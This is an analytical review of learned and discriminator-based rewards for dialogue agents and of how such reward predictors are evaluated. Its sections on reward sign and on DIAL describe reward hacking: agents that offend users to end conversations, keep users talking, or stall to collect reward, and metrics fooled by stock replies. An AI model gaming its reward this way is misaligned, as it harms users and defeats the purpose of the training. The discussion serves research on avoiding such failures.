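If the entropy bonus has weight $\lambda$, the best policy gives each dialogue a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)/\lambda}$, which here is $p_{\text{human}}(x)^{1/\lambda}$. The weight that worked best was 0.1. At that weight, if a dialogue is twice as common as another among people, an agent trained with an ideal reward would produce it $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as often as the other, so it would strongly favour stock phrases.

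Crowdworkers rated five systems' replies to lines from film scripts on a scale from 0 (unusable) to 2 (good). The table shows four of the systems.

| System | Average rating | Share rated 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 0.40 | 69% |
| The 2017 method | 0.39 | 70% |
| The 2017 method with the entropy bonus | 0.53 | 59% |
| Reward for every word, with the entropy bonus | 0.54 | 59% |

In this test, the group's own implementation of the 2017 method was no better than copying. Nearly all of the improvement in the ratings came from the entropy bonus. The new reward had a small advantage when crowdworkers compared replies directly, winning 36% of the comparisons with the third system and losing 27%. Agreement between the crowdworkers was low, and most replies from even the best system were unusable.

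### Why the sign of the reward affects the length of a conversation

There are three common ways to turn $D$ into a reward:

| $D$ | $\log D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

The log-odds are the sum of the other two rewards, $\log D$ and $-\log(1-D)$. All three increase with $D$, so they rank single replies in the same order. Chirra and colleagues use the density ratio to describe how they differ. $\log D$ mainly penalises what the agent does more often than people, while $-\log(1-D)$ mainly rewards what it does less often. The log-odds do both equally.

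The two rewards differ more when an agent collects a reward at every turn and can affect when the conversation ends. Each further turn lowers the total under $\log D$, which is always negative, and raises it under $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive.

Compare conversations of five and ten turns, with $D$ at 0.4 throughout in the worse ones and 0.6 in the better ones. Without discounting, the totals are:

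| Conversation | $\log D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five turns, worse | −4.58 | 2.55 | −2.03 |
| Five turns, better | −2.55 | 4.58 | 2.03 |
| Ten turns, worse | −9.16 | 5.11 | −4.05 |
| Ten turns, better | −5.11 | 9.16 | 4.05 |

Under $\log D$, the worse five-turn conversation scores higher than the better ten-turn one (−4.58 against −5.11), so an agent can gain by offending the user to end the conversation early. Under $-\log(1-D)$, the worse ten-turn conversation scores higher than the better five-turn one (5.11 against 4.58), so the agent gains by keeping the user talking. The log-odds give the better conversation the higher score in both comparisons.

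Li and colleagues (2017) avoided the problem by scoring one reply at a time. The evidence that it matters in training comes from simulated robots and simple games. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated hopping robot with the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and a discriminator that had learned nothing. The discriminator gave 0.5 for every movement, so the reward was always 0.69 per step. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's performance, because an episode ends when it falls and staying upright therefore earns more reward. Good results with this formula may therefore depend little on what the discriminator has learned.

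The same formula failed completely when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated how strong the incentive to stall can be. Suppose a perfect discriminator pays $R$ for a step the expert would take and nothing for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect $R$. Or it can step away, step back for $R$, step away again, and so on forever, which is worth

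$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}R.$$

This exceeds $R$ whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.618. At 0.99, the value Cuayáhuitl and colleagues used for their chatbots, stalling is worth about 50 times as much as finishing.

Negative rewards work well when an episode ends only if the agent reaches the goal. But in some of Jena and colleagues' games, an episode also ended when the agent opened the wrong door or touched lava, and agents trained with the negative reward $\log D$ settled on poor policies. Conversations can also end badly, for example when the user gives up.

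Jena and colleagues recommend using the discriminator's log-odds as the reward. They prove that the agent then has no reason to stall or quit, but the proof assumes a discriminator that gives a reward of $+R$ for every expert step and $-R$ for every other step. Early in training, a real discriminator easily classifies nearly all of the agent's steps as not the expert's, so nearly all of their log-odds are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents then commonly learn to end episodes early.

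Most of these methods implicitly give the agent zero reward once an episode is over, which encourages it to finish early when the reward for each step is negative and to keep going when it is positive. To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues treat being finished as a state that the discriminator can score like any other. In dialogue, hanging up after two turns would then earn a low reward if people seldom do it. Jena and colleagues found that this method learned slowly and did badly in games with several possible endings, because it did not distinguish well between good and bad ones.

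### DIAL and the change in log-odds

Another solution is to reward each message for how much it changes the discriminator's estimate. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) did this in *DIAL* for a user simulator, a model that writes what a human user would say. Their company, Slingshot AI, makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, and they wanted to test new versions on simulated users before real people used them. Resemblance to people is the actual goal for a simulator, but not for the chatbot itself.

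They started with Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion weights, and trained it by copying on up to 160,000 real sessions. The model also received a summary of the user's background and earlier sessions. A smaller language model served as the discriminator. After each user message it estimated the probability $p_t$ that the session so far was real. The reward for message $t$ is

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

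Suppose the discriminator's estimate that a dialogue is human starts at 0.5 and is 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 after each of three messages. The log-odds are then 0, 0.85, −0.41 and 0.41. Each message's reward is the change in log-odds, so the rewards are 0.85, −1.25 and 0.81. The second message is evidently the one that sounded wrong. These rewards assign credit between messages without the many sampled completions that the 2017 method needed to assign credit between words.

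When the rewards are added up, everything cancels except the last value and the first:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

In the example, the sum is 0.41. Ten more messages would change it only if they changed the final estimate, so session length alone does not raise or lower the total.

The density ratio shows what a single reward means. If the discriminator is optimal and the same chatbot took part in the real and simulated sessions, the chatbot's lines cancel, and

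$$r_t = \log\frac{p_{\text{human}}(u_t \mid h_t)}{p_{\text{sim}}(u_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $u_t$ is the user's message, $h_t$ is the conversation before it, and $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's probability. The reward is positive if a real user would be likelier than the simulator to write that message at that point.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The simulator talks to a range of chatbots, and a new discriminator learns to tell these sessions from real ones.
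2. The program finds the messages with the lowest and highest rewards and has the simulator write eight alternatives at each of those points.
3. It pairs a high-reward alternative with a low-reward one, and keeps the pair only if the first reward is positive and the second negative.
4. The simulator learns from the pairs by direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

DPO needs no reward during the update itself. For a preferred message $u^+$ and a rejected message $u^-$, it minimises

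$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(u^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(u^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u^- \mid h)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the simulator in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the simulator from the previous round, $\sigma$ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred message's probability to the rejected message's probability rises relative to its value in the previous round.

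Zhu and colleagues ran three rounds. Copying had made the simulator repetitive. In its sessions, 73% of the word pairs were distinct, compared with 86% for real users. After the third round, the simulator's figure was 84%.

The paper reports that discriminator accuracy fell from near-perfect to near-random. For two of the refined simulators, accuracy was near-random only on the opening message, at 53% and 54%, and had risen to 87% and 90% by the 25th turn. Each discriminator trained on only 1,600 sessions, and a better one might have found more differences.

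People had more trouble telling real sessions from simulated ones. Four annotators looked at pairs containing one of each and tried to pick the real one. They were wrong 33% of the time for the simulator that had only copied, and 36%, 44% and 45% of the time after the first, second and third rounds. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. With 100 judgements per simulator, the trend is suggestive but the exact order is uncertain.

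### Matching the failures of a real chatbot

Simulated users are useful for testing chatbots if the chatbots fail with them as they do with real people. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 read whole sessions and mark the chatbot messages that had any of more than 35 faults, such as dismissing the user's feelings or going in circles. It marked 3.02% of chatbot messages in real sessions. When general language models were only prompted to act as users, it marked 0.98% to 2.54%, because these simulated users were too agreeable. With simulators trained on real sessions, it marked 3.07% to 3.31%, so imitation alone was enough to get the overall rate about right.

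The adversarial rounds seem to have helped with the finer detail. The table shows the correlation between 14 chatbots' failure rates in simulation and their failure rates with real users, and how much the mix of faults in simulation differed from the real mix.

| Simulator | Correlation | Divergence in mix of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Round 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Round 2 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
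| Round 3 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Fourteen chatbots is a small sample. The usual 95% interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.51 to 0.94, and the one around 0.53 runs from about 0 to 0.83, so the improvement could be much smaller than it looks. Each simulator also comes from a single training run.

The "real" failure rates come from GPT-5's counts. A human annotator who checked 100 sessions agreed with only 45% of the faults GPT-5 marked and found that it had missed 14% of the real faults. The correlation therefore shows that GPT-5 marks down similar chatbots in both settings, which is useful but weaker than predicting failures that people would recognise.

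Zhu and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which Slingshot had retrained three chatbots to reduce their faults, using data from the simulator. In simulation, the failure rate rose for all three after retraining. Among real users, it rose for two, though clearly for only one of them, and fell for the third, from 1.54% to 1.42%, a change small enough to be chance. Zhu and colleagues describe the trends as consistent for all three, but the third chatbot's figures don't support this. The simulator in this comparison was the one trained only to copy, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of the adversarial rounds.

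### Whether separate rounds prevent reward hacking

Zhu and colleagues argue that a simulator under continuous reinforcement learning would exploit patterns that score well without being realistic, unless someone kept retraining the discriminator. In DIAL, the simulator learns from a fixed set of pairs in each round, so it never optimises against the discriminator directly. They conclude that this structure "naturally prevents reward hacking".

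The structure limits how far training can go wrong, because the pairs contain only messages that the simulator could already write, and it goes through them once before a new discriminator takes over. But a fixed set of pairs preserves the discriminator's mistakes. Suppose real users make typing errors and the simulator makes too few. The discriminator will treat errors as a sign of a real user, the preferred messages will tend to contain them, and the simulator may learn to make far too many. Nothing within the round corrects this, but the next discriminator can, because it trains on simulated sessions full of typing errors. The protection against such mistakes therefore comes from retraining the discriminator, which Li and colleagues did much more often in 2017.

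One measurement, the share of distinct words in a session, fits this picture of overshooting and correction. It went from 0.38 before the first round to 0.47, then 0.44, then 0.46, compared with 0.48 for real users. Zhu and colleagues call the behaviour oscillatory and say they discard the less clear-cut pairs to prevent over-correction.

There is no sign of serious reward hacking over three rounds, since the human judgements and the match with real failures improved along with the discriminator's scores. But Zhu and colleagues did not report a comparison with continuous reinforcement learning against the same discriminator, or a long series of rounds in which small exploits could build up, so their results are compatible with the claim but do not test it.

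## Checking predictions against the constructed labels

The easiest way to check a reward predictor is to scramble conversations it was not trained on and compare its scores with the constructed labels. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues did this in 2018 with 999 held-out Persona-Chat dialogues, which yielded 8,704 test examples. To find out how much of a conversation the predictor needs, they compared its six versions, which take from 1 to 50 sentences as input. They trained each version ten times and averaged the Pearson correlation between the predicted scores and the labels.

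The correlation was weak with 1 or 3 sentences, moderate with 5 and strong with 10 or more. It was highest with 25. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues repeat these findings in their 2019 companion paper and conclude that the reward is suitable for training chatbots, provided the predictor reads a long history.

The small advantage of 25 sentences over 50 probably has little to do with the amount of history included. Test dialogues average between 15 and 16 sentences, so a window of 25 usually covers the whole dialogue, and the longer window mostly adds blanks. Averaging over ten runs reduces the effect of chance in training, but every run used copies of the same 999 conversations.

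### How much of the pattern comes from the label

The label covers the whole dialogue, so a predictor that reads only part of it misses part of the count, however well it recognises foreign replies. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues did not calculate how much this limits the correlation, though the calculation is short.

Take an eight-turn dialogue in which the program has replaced the first $n$ replies, with $n$ equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Suppose a perfect detector reads only the last turn. The reply there is foreign only when $n = 8$. If it is real, $n$ could be anything from 0 to 7, and the best guess is the average, 3.5. The variance of these guesses around the overall mean of 4 is

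$$\tfrac{1}{9}(8-4)^2 + \tfrac{8}{9}(3.5-4)^2 = 2.$$

The variance of $n$ itself is $20/3$. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the ratio, $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55. The label is $8 - 2n$, so the same limit applies to it.

For a dialogue of $T$ turns, of which the detector reads the last $k$, the limit is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{m(m^2-1)}{M(M^2-1)}}, \qquad M = T+1, \quad m = M-k.$$

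Here $M$ is the number of copies of the dialogue, and $m$ is the number that look undamaged in the part the detector reads. If the program scattered its replacements at random, the limit would be $\sqrt{k(T+2)/(T(k+2))}$. For eight turns, the two formulas give:

| Turns read | First $n$ replies replaced | $n$ replies replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
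| 4 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues do not state which sentences a short window keeps, but the limits are the same for the first $k$ turns as for the last $k$. Each turn has two sentences, so ten sentences cover five turns and have a limit of 0.96. Three sentences contain one or two of the agent's replies, for a limit of 0.55 or 0.73. The limit for a single sentence must be close to zero, because a person wrote it in either case and there is no other sentence for it to be inconsistent with.

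So the label alone would make the correlation climb steeply at first and level off at around ten sentences, as it did in the experiment. But the label doesn't explain the whole result, because the actual correlation at three sentences was weak, and even the lower limit of 0.55 would usually count as moderate. The predictor must also have failed to recognise some foreign replies, and a longer history may have helped it recognise more of them. An experiment to separate the two effects would need to have the model judge a single reply and vary only how much of the preceding conversation it reads.

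Other evidence suggests that a few lines are enough to recognise most random replies. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) presented DailyDialog++, the dataset with several good and bad replies for each context. The contexts average only 3.3 lines. RUBER, a scoring model that uses GRUs like the 2018 predictor, classified 78% of good and random replies correctly. However, RUBER is much larger than the 2018 predictor and had also trained on 20 million Reddit contexts.

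### What a strong correlation establishes

A strong correlation shows that the predictor can detect this kind of scrambling in new conversations from the same source. It can't have done this by memorising sentences, because Cuayáhuitl and colleagues report that only 720 sentences, less than 5% of the test sentences, occur in both the training and the test data. But the same pool of paid workers wrote both sets under the same instructions, and the same program scrambled them.

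The predictor might not need to follow the conversation. If the damage always starts at the beginning, B's fourth reply alone is enough to tell whether $n$ is at least 4. On eight-turn dialogues, a model that checked only this reply could reach a correlation of 0.87, which is higher than the limit for a model that reads the last three turns.

Adding up a whole dialogue also hides mistakes about individual replies. Suppose a detector judges each reply correctly with probability $p$, makes its mistakes independently, and counts the replies it considers foreign. Its correlation with the label is

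$$r = \frac{(2p-1)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{(2p-1)^2\sigma^2 + T p(1-p)}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $n$. For eight turns and $p = 0.8$, this is 0.81. A detector that gets one reply in five wrong can therefore have a strong correlation, because many of its mistakes cancel out. They don't cancel out when an agent uses the detector to choose its next sentence.

The correlation of 0.81 also depends on the test including badly damaged dialogues. On dialogues with at most two foreign replies, which are closer to a competent agent's conversations, the same detector's correlation would be 0.40.

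### Wrong replies that share words with the conversation

Sai and colleagues asked annotators to write wrong replies that a model could not reject just by comparing topics. The annotators took words from the conversation, or closely related words, and used them in a reply that made no sense there. In one conversation, a speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute, and the other doesn't believe it. "Start your timer, here we go" is a good reply, while "Push up the window and look out for a minute" is an adversarial one.

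Sai and colleagues trained several models to tell good replies from random ones and tested them on the adversarial replies. Their own model, DEB, starts from BERT, a pretrained language model, and trains on 727 million Reddit exchanges and then on DailyDialog++. BERT+DNN pools BERT's word vectors without regard to word order and adds a small network. The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of good and bad replies, so guessing would score 50%.

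| Model | Random replies | Adversarial replies | Adversarial replies, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | 75% | 60% | 87% |
| RUBER | 78% | 65% | 84% |
| RUBER-Large | 82% | 69% | 87% |
| DEB | 88% | 67% | 93% |

DEB had the highest accuracy on random replies, but it accepted more than half of the adversarial ones. Pretraining on Reddit had helped little with adversarial replies because the wrong replies in the Reddit data were random too. Before any training on DailyDialog++, this pretraining raised accuracy on random replies from 73% to 84%, but on adversarial replies only from 58% to 60%. Adding harder examples to DEB's training, in the form of adversarial replies for only about 100 contexts, helped more than the huge number of easy Reddit examples and raised the share of adversarial replies it rejected from 46% to 71%.

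The high scores in the last column may partly reflect the annotators' habits. Their adversarial replies average 13.8 words and the good replies 10.1, so length alone is a clue. When RUBER-Large was trained only on adversarial replies, it reached 90% on new ones but 64% on random replies. The random replies should have been easier if it had learned what makes a reply fit, so it had probably learned something about how annotators write wrong answers.

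Sai and colleagues also had people check 500 of the random replies, and 95% were wrong for their context. The sampling had excluded short replies that might fit any context. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues mention no such filter for the Persona-Chat scrambling, so its share of accidentally good replies may be higher.

### Hard examples without annotators

Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, tried to generate adversarial replies automatically. They first collected mistakes that a model can miss if it mainly compares topics. Some replies get the time wrong, as when a speaker who is asked about plans for Monday answers, "Yesterday, I celebrated my daughter's wedding anniversary." Others would make sense only from the other speaker, as when a job applicant offers to pay the interviewer for overtime. The list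 also includes wrong names, contradictions, replies that don't address the last remark, an unsuitable tone and bad grammar.

One method, mask-and-fill, blanks out parts of a relevant sentence and has a language model fill them in to fit an unrelated conversation. For example, a hotel guest's reply about enjoying the stay becomes a reply about enjoying "the marriage". Another method has a language model write a reply to an unrelated conversation using keywords from the original conversation. In one example, the question is how long it took to get a license, and the generated reply is "We will bring our license and documents."

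They trained the same BERT-based classifier with different wrong replies and tested it on DailyDialog++:

| Wrong replies used in training | Accuracy on adversarial replies | Accuracy on random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 78% | 89% |
| Random, plus real replies with similar wording | 84% | 88% |
| Random, plus mask-and-fill | 87% | 88% |
| Random, plus replies built from related keywords | 87% | 89% |
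| Random, plus replies written by annotators | 91% | 88% |

The generated replies closed about 70% of the gap between random and human-written examples, and the keyword method barely reduced performance on random replies. This is strong evidence that constructed labels can be improved without annotators. Constructing labels this way would have been a natural improvement to the 2018 method.

The classifier did not learn to accept indirect answers from any of the training sets. "It is supposed to rain this week" is a reasonable reply to "Will you join us for the concert?", but the models scored it low. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a lack of social and common-sense knowledge.

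### Language models reject good replies instead

General language models have much more of that knowledge. *DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them with a small model trained on DailyDialog++ at classifying the dataset's good and adversarial replies.

| Model | Good replies accepted | Adversarial replies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 97% |
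| Gemini | 81% | 95% |
| Claude 3 | 81% | 96% |
| Small trained model | 92% | 90% |

Shared words seldom led the language models to accept a bad reply, but even the best model rejected about one good reply in five. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. The cut-off could also explain some of the imbalance, since a more lenient one would accept more replies, both good and bad. The small model had an advantage because it was trained on replies by the same annotators, so it could also have learned any clue from the length of the replies.

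If used as a reward, a scorer that rejects good replies would tend to push an agent towards the most obvious answer, because unusual but suitable replies would score low. A scorer that accepts bad replies does a different kind of damage. Overall accuracy, which was 89% for GPT-4 and 91% for the small model, does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4 write five good and five adversarial replies for each of many Persona-Chat contexts. In one context, a speaker has just finished an art project, and the other speaker asks whether they are an artist. The adversarial reply is "Finished up with the new book by my favorite author." People checked a sample of 1,200 generated replies from Persona-Chat and another dataset, and approved over 98% of them. It is therefore now easy to make a harder test on Persona-Chat, the corpus that Cuayáhuitl and colleagues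 used.

### Checks that would tell more

An agent has to choose between replies to the same remark, so it is useful to check whether a model can rank them. This check also prevents the model from scoring well merely because some conversations are easier than others. Gupta and colleagues gave a ranking model one good reply and five wrong ones. After training on random wrong replies, the model ranked the good reply first 85% of the time against random wrong replies, but 68% of the time against adversarial ones. Adding mask-and-fill replies to its training raised its accuracy against adversarial replies to 76%.

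The scrambled dialogues allow a similar check without extra work. Copies $n$ and $n+1$ of a dialogue differ in a single reply, and a predictor should give copy $n$ the higher score. The share of pairs it ranks correctly would show how useful it is to an agent better than the correlation over all copies would.

Even then, one side of each comparison is a real human reply, and an agent may have to choose among candidates that include no human reply. *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (2020) reports that metrics that compare a candidate with the original human reply correlated much less with people's ratings once the original was removed from the candidates. The metrics could be used to separate the original from the other replies, but were poor at ranking the rest by quality.

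Testing a model on a second corpus shows how much of what it learned is specific to the first. Sai and colleagues tested their models on other conversations without further training, again with random wrong replies. On Persona-Chat, RUBER's accuracy fell from 78% to 61%, and DEB's from 88% to 79%. On Holl-E, a set of conversations about films, DEB's accuracy was only 63%, probably because the random replies there are also about films.

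The check should also control for length. Length doesn't help predict the label across all the scrambled copies, but among undamaged dialogues the label is the number of turns, so a predictor could get a perfect correlation by counting lines. Comparing only dialogues of equal length would rule this out.

Moving the bad replies tests whether a predictor relies on their position. A predictor trained on dialogues with bad openings should also give low scores to dialogues that start well and then get worse, and to dialogues with bad replies scattered throughout. If its correlation with the constructed labels drops sharply on these dialogues, it was relying on where the program placed the bad replies.

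Metrics can do badly on unfamiliar kinds of damage. When Sai and colleagues reversed the word order of good replies, DEB still accepted 60% of them, compared with 88% of the originals, and RUBER accepted 71%, compared with 78%. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, tested whether simple tricks, such as repeating an earlier line or always giving the same stock reply, could outscore a real reply. They found that metrics which agree equally well with people can differ in how vulnerable they are to such tricks. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, tested prompted language models on many kinds of damage, from swapped names to contradictions, and found none that was robust to all of them.

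Tests are most useful when the damage resembles mistakes that agents make. Gupta and colleagues trained one classifier on good replies damaged by swapping pronouns, names and numbers. It did no better on the annotators' adversarial replies than a classifier trained on random replies. But it agreed more closely with people's ratings of replies from real dialogue systems, probably because those systems make more of these mistakes.

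## Checking predictions against people's ratings

A model that accurately predicts the constructed label has learned to detect scrambling. In 2019, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues ran a study with human judges to test whether the reward also reflects what people think of a conversation. The reward correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.90 to 0.91, well above the 0.4 that is considered respectable in this field. However, the dialogues ranged from real conversations to nonsense, so the high correlation is less informative than it looks.

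### 15 judges and 22,500 ratings

The study used 100 dialogues from the Persona-Chat test set. A's lines stayed as they were, and five agents each supplied their own version of B. At every turn an agent chose from 20 sentences, which were the real B's reply and 19 distractors (wrong replies drawn at random from other dialogues). The paper names the agents as follows:

- *Upper Bound* always gave the real human reply.
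- *Lower Bound* picked a random sentence from another dialogue.
- *Ensemble* was a group of 100 chatbots trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward predictor deciding which one to use.
- *Single Agent* was one such chatbot.
- *Seq2Seq* was a neural network trained to reproduce human replies.

Each of the 15 judges read all 500 dialogues in random order and answered three questions about each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for a total of 22,500 ratings. The fluency question was "Is the dialogue naturally articulated as written by a human?" Judges also rated whether the dialogue was interesting and pleasant to read (engagingness) and whether it was free of contradictions (consistency).

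The judges rated Upper Bound highest and Lower Bound lowest. In between, Ensemble scored higher than Seq2Seq, and Seq2Seq higher than Single Agent, the same order the reward gave them. Ensemble's lead over Seq2Seq was statistically significant on all three questions (p = 0.03 for fluency, p < 0.01 for the other two).

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues then compared the reward of each dialogue with its average human rating and found correlations of 0.90 to 0.91. They took this as support for training chatbots on the reward.

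It is not entirely clear whether they used the predicted rewards or the constructed labels. The plot's caption refers to predicted rewards, but the text describes rewards "derived from our reward function", which could mean the labels. They also added random noise to the reward axis to make the points easier to see, which is common for whole numbers like the labels but would hardly be needed for a network's predictions. If they used the labels, the correlation provides no information about the predictor's mistakes.

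A person had written every reply the judges read. In one dialogue from the rating form, A announces a pregnancy, B answers, "it was my favorite toy as a child", and A goes on to talk about expecting twins. So when an agent chose a bad reply, it damaged the conversation the same way the scrambling program does. The study shows that people dislike scrambled conversations, but it did not test dull replies or machine-written ones.

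The three questions may also have measured much the same thing. Lower Bound came last even on fluency, although its sentences were as human as the others', and the three correlations were almost identical. The judges were probably rating whether the conversation made sense on all three questions.

### What pooling does to a correlation

The paper does not state which agents' dialogues went into the correlation, but it was probably all five. If so, the data combined a group of very good dialogues with a larger group of mostly bad ones, since Upper Bound's average reward was close to the maximum and the other four agents' averages were all negative. A correlation over such a mix can be high even if the reward can't rank the dialogues within either group.

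Suppose that one fifth of the dialogues are human, with an average reward of 7 and an average rating of 4.5. The other four fifths are scrambled, with averages of −7 and 1.5. Within each group, rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and ratings have one of 0.5, and there is no relation between the two. The groups differ by 14 points of reward and 3 points of rating, and the product of their shares is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The pooled correlation is therefore

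$$r = \frac{0.16 \times 14 \times 3}{\sqrt{(0.16 \times 14^2 + 1^2)(0.16 \times 3^2 + 0.5^2)}} = \frac{6.72}{\sqrt{32.36 \times 1.69}} \approx 0.91.$$

These numbers are invented and do not reconstruct the study's data. They show that a reward can reach a correlation of 0.91 whether it is good at telling better scrambled dialogues from worse ones or cannot do so at all.

In general, a pooled correlation is the sum of a part from differences between groups and a part from differences within them:

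$$r = r_B\sqrt{f_x f_y} + r_W\sqrt{(1-f_x)(1-f_y)}.$$

Here $r_B$ is the correlation between the group averages and $r_W$ is the correlation within groups. The share of the variance in rewards that comes from differences between groups is $f_x$, and $f_y$ is the same share for ratings. In the example, $f_x$ is 0.97 and $f_y$ is 0.85, which gives

$$r = 0.91\,r_B + 0.07\,r_W.$$

The within-group correlation has little effect on the pooled correlation. With $r_B = 1$, the pooled correlation is 0.98 if the reward ranks the dialogues within each group perfectly, and still 0.84 if it ranks them exactly backwards.

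The 2019 paper doesn't report the correlation between predictions and ratings within each agent's dialogues. Calculating it would need no new ratings, since there are already 100 dialogues per agent and 15 judges for each. A hundred dialogues are enough to estimate a correlation near zero to within about 0.2. Ensemble's dialogues would probably be the most informative, because they mix real and random replies. Upper Bound's would be the least informative, because the constructed label of an undamaged dialogue is just its number of turns.

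Correlations tend to shrink when the bad systems are removed. In *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (2023), Khayrallah, Akhtar and colleagues trained 1,750 small chatbots with different settings and used a range of automatic metrics to score replies from these and six public models. The metrics correlated with one another much more strongly across all the systems than across the best ones. These correlations are only between metrics, but the paper cites a 2020 machine translation study by Nitika Mathur and colleagues that found the same pattern in correlations between metrics and human judgements.

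### Why 0.90 and 0.40 are not comparable

The 2019 figure is more than twice the 0.40 of Serban and colleagues' predictor, which learned from paid ratings. Both studies used people's opinions this time, but the difference still doesn't show that scrambling works better than paying for ratings.

Serban's group had raters grade single candidate replies, according to Cuayáhuitl and colleagues (2018). The judges in 2019 graded whole dialogues of about eight turns, where mistakes about individual replies partly cancel out. The 2019 dialogues also included perfect transcripts and random sentences, so their quality varied about as widely as it could.

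Averaging over 15 judges helps too. If two judges' ratings of the same item correlate at $\rho$, a perfect predictor of general opinion will correlate with the average of $k$ judges at

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

In *RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017), nine volunteers rated chatbot replies, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.47 to 0.49 on average. With $\rho = 0.48$, the highest correlation a predictor can reach is 0.69 with a single judge's ratings and 0.97 with the average of 15 judges' ratings. A predictor that correlates at 0.40 with single ratings would correlate at 0.56 with the average of 15, even though its predictions are the same.

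A fair comparison would run both predictors on the same replies, with the same judges.

### Other scorers that learn from random replies

RUBER is a close relative of the 2018 predictor, and several groups have tested it against people's ratings. It combines two scores. One measures how similar a reply is to the reply a person actually gave. The other ignores the human reply and estimates whether the candidate fits the previous message. To train this second scorer, Tao and colleagues used real replies $r$ to messages $q$, paired each with a random reply $r^-$, and minimised

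$$\max\{0,\ \Delta - s(q, r) + s(q, r^-)\}.$$

The loss reaches zero once the real reply outscores the random one by at least the margin $\Delta$.

The second scorer was trained on 1.4 million exchanges from Douban, a Chinese forum, and tested on two chatbots, one that retrieved existing replies and one that wrote its own. Used alone, it correlated with the volunteers' ratings at 0.43 for the first chatbot and 0.41 for the second. Adding the comparison with the human reply raised these correlations to about 0.46 and 0.45. Each figure covers only one chatbot's replies, so differences in quality between the chatbots can't have produced it. This is good evidence that training on random wrong replies can teach a model something about how people judge replies.

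Tao and colleagues call RUBER's correlation with the volunteers' ratings near-human because it is close to the correlation between volunteers. That is generous if they compared RUBER with the volunteers' average, as seems likely. Given how much the volunteers agreed with each other, one volunteer's ratings would correlate with the average of the other eight at about 0.65.

RUBER did less well in later tests. In *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings* (2019), its second scorer had a correlation of 0.28 with people's ratings of 300 exchanges, and 0.38 when its word vectors came from the language model BERT. Replacing its recurrent network with a plain average of word vectors lowered the correlation from 0.28 to 0.16. The 2018 predictor also averages word vectors, but only within each sentence. In *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response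 Evaluators*, the full RUBER had a correlation of 0.37, while a newer evaluator based on RoBERTa and trained with some human scores reached 0.64.

Ma and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between constructed labels and ratings, because their labels are nearly the same as the 2018 labels. Their model, SelF-Eval, was right 93% of the time when classifying dialogues as intact, having one replaced turn, or having more than one. But its correlation with ratings of conversations between real users and chatbots was only 0.16. These conversations came from DSTC9, a research competition, and were much longer than the training dialogues, which made the test hard. The older metrics in the comparison did worse.

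On a different collection of rated conversations, SelF-Eval's scores had a Spearman correlation with overall quality ratings of 0.44 for whole dialogues and 0.29 for single replies. When Ma and colleagues trained it only to separate intact dialogues from damaged ones, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.14. So labels that reflect the amount of damage, as the 2018 labels do, seem more useful than simple good-or-bad labels.

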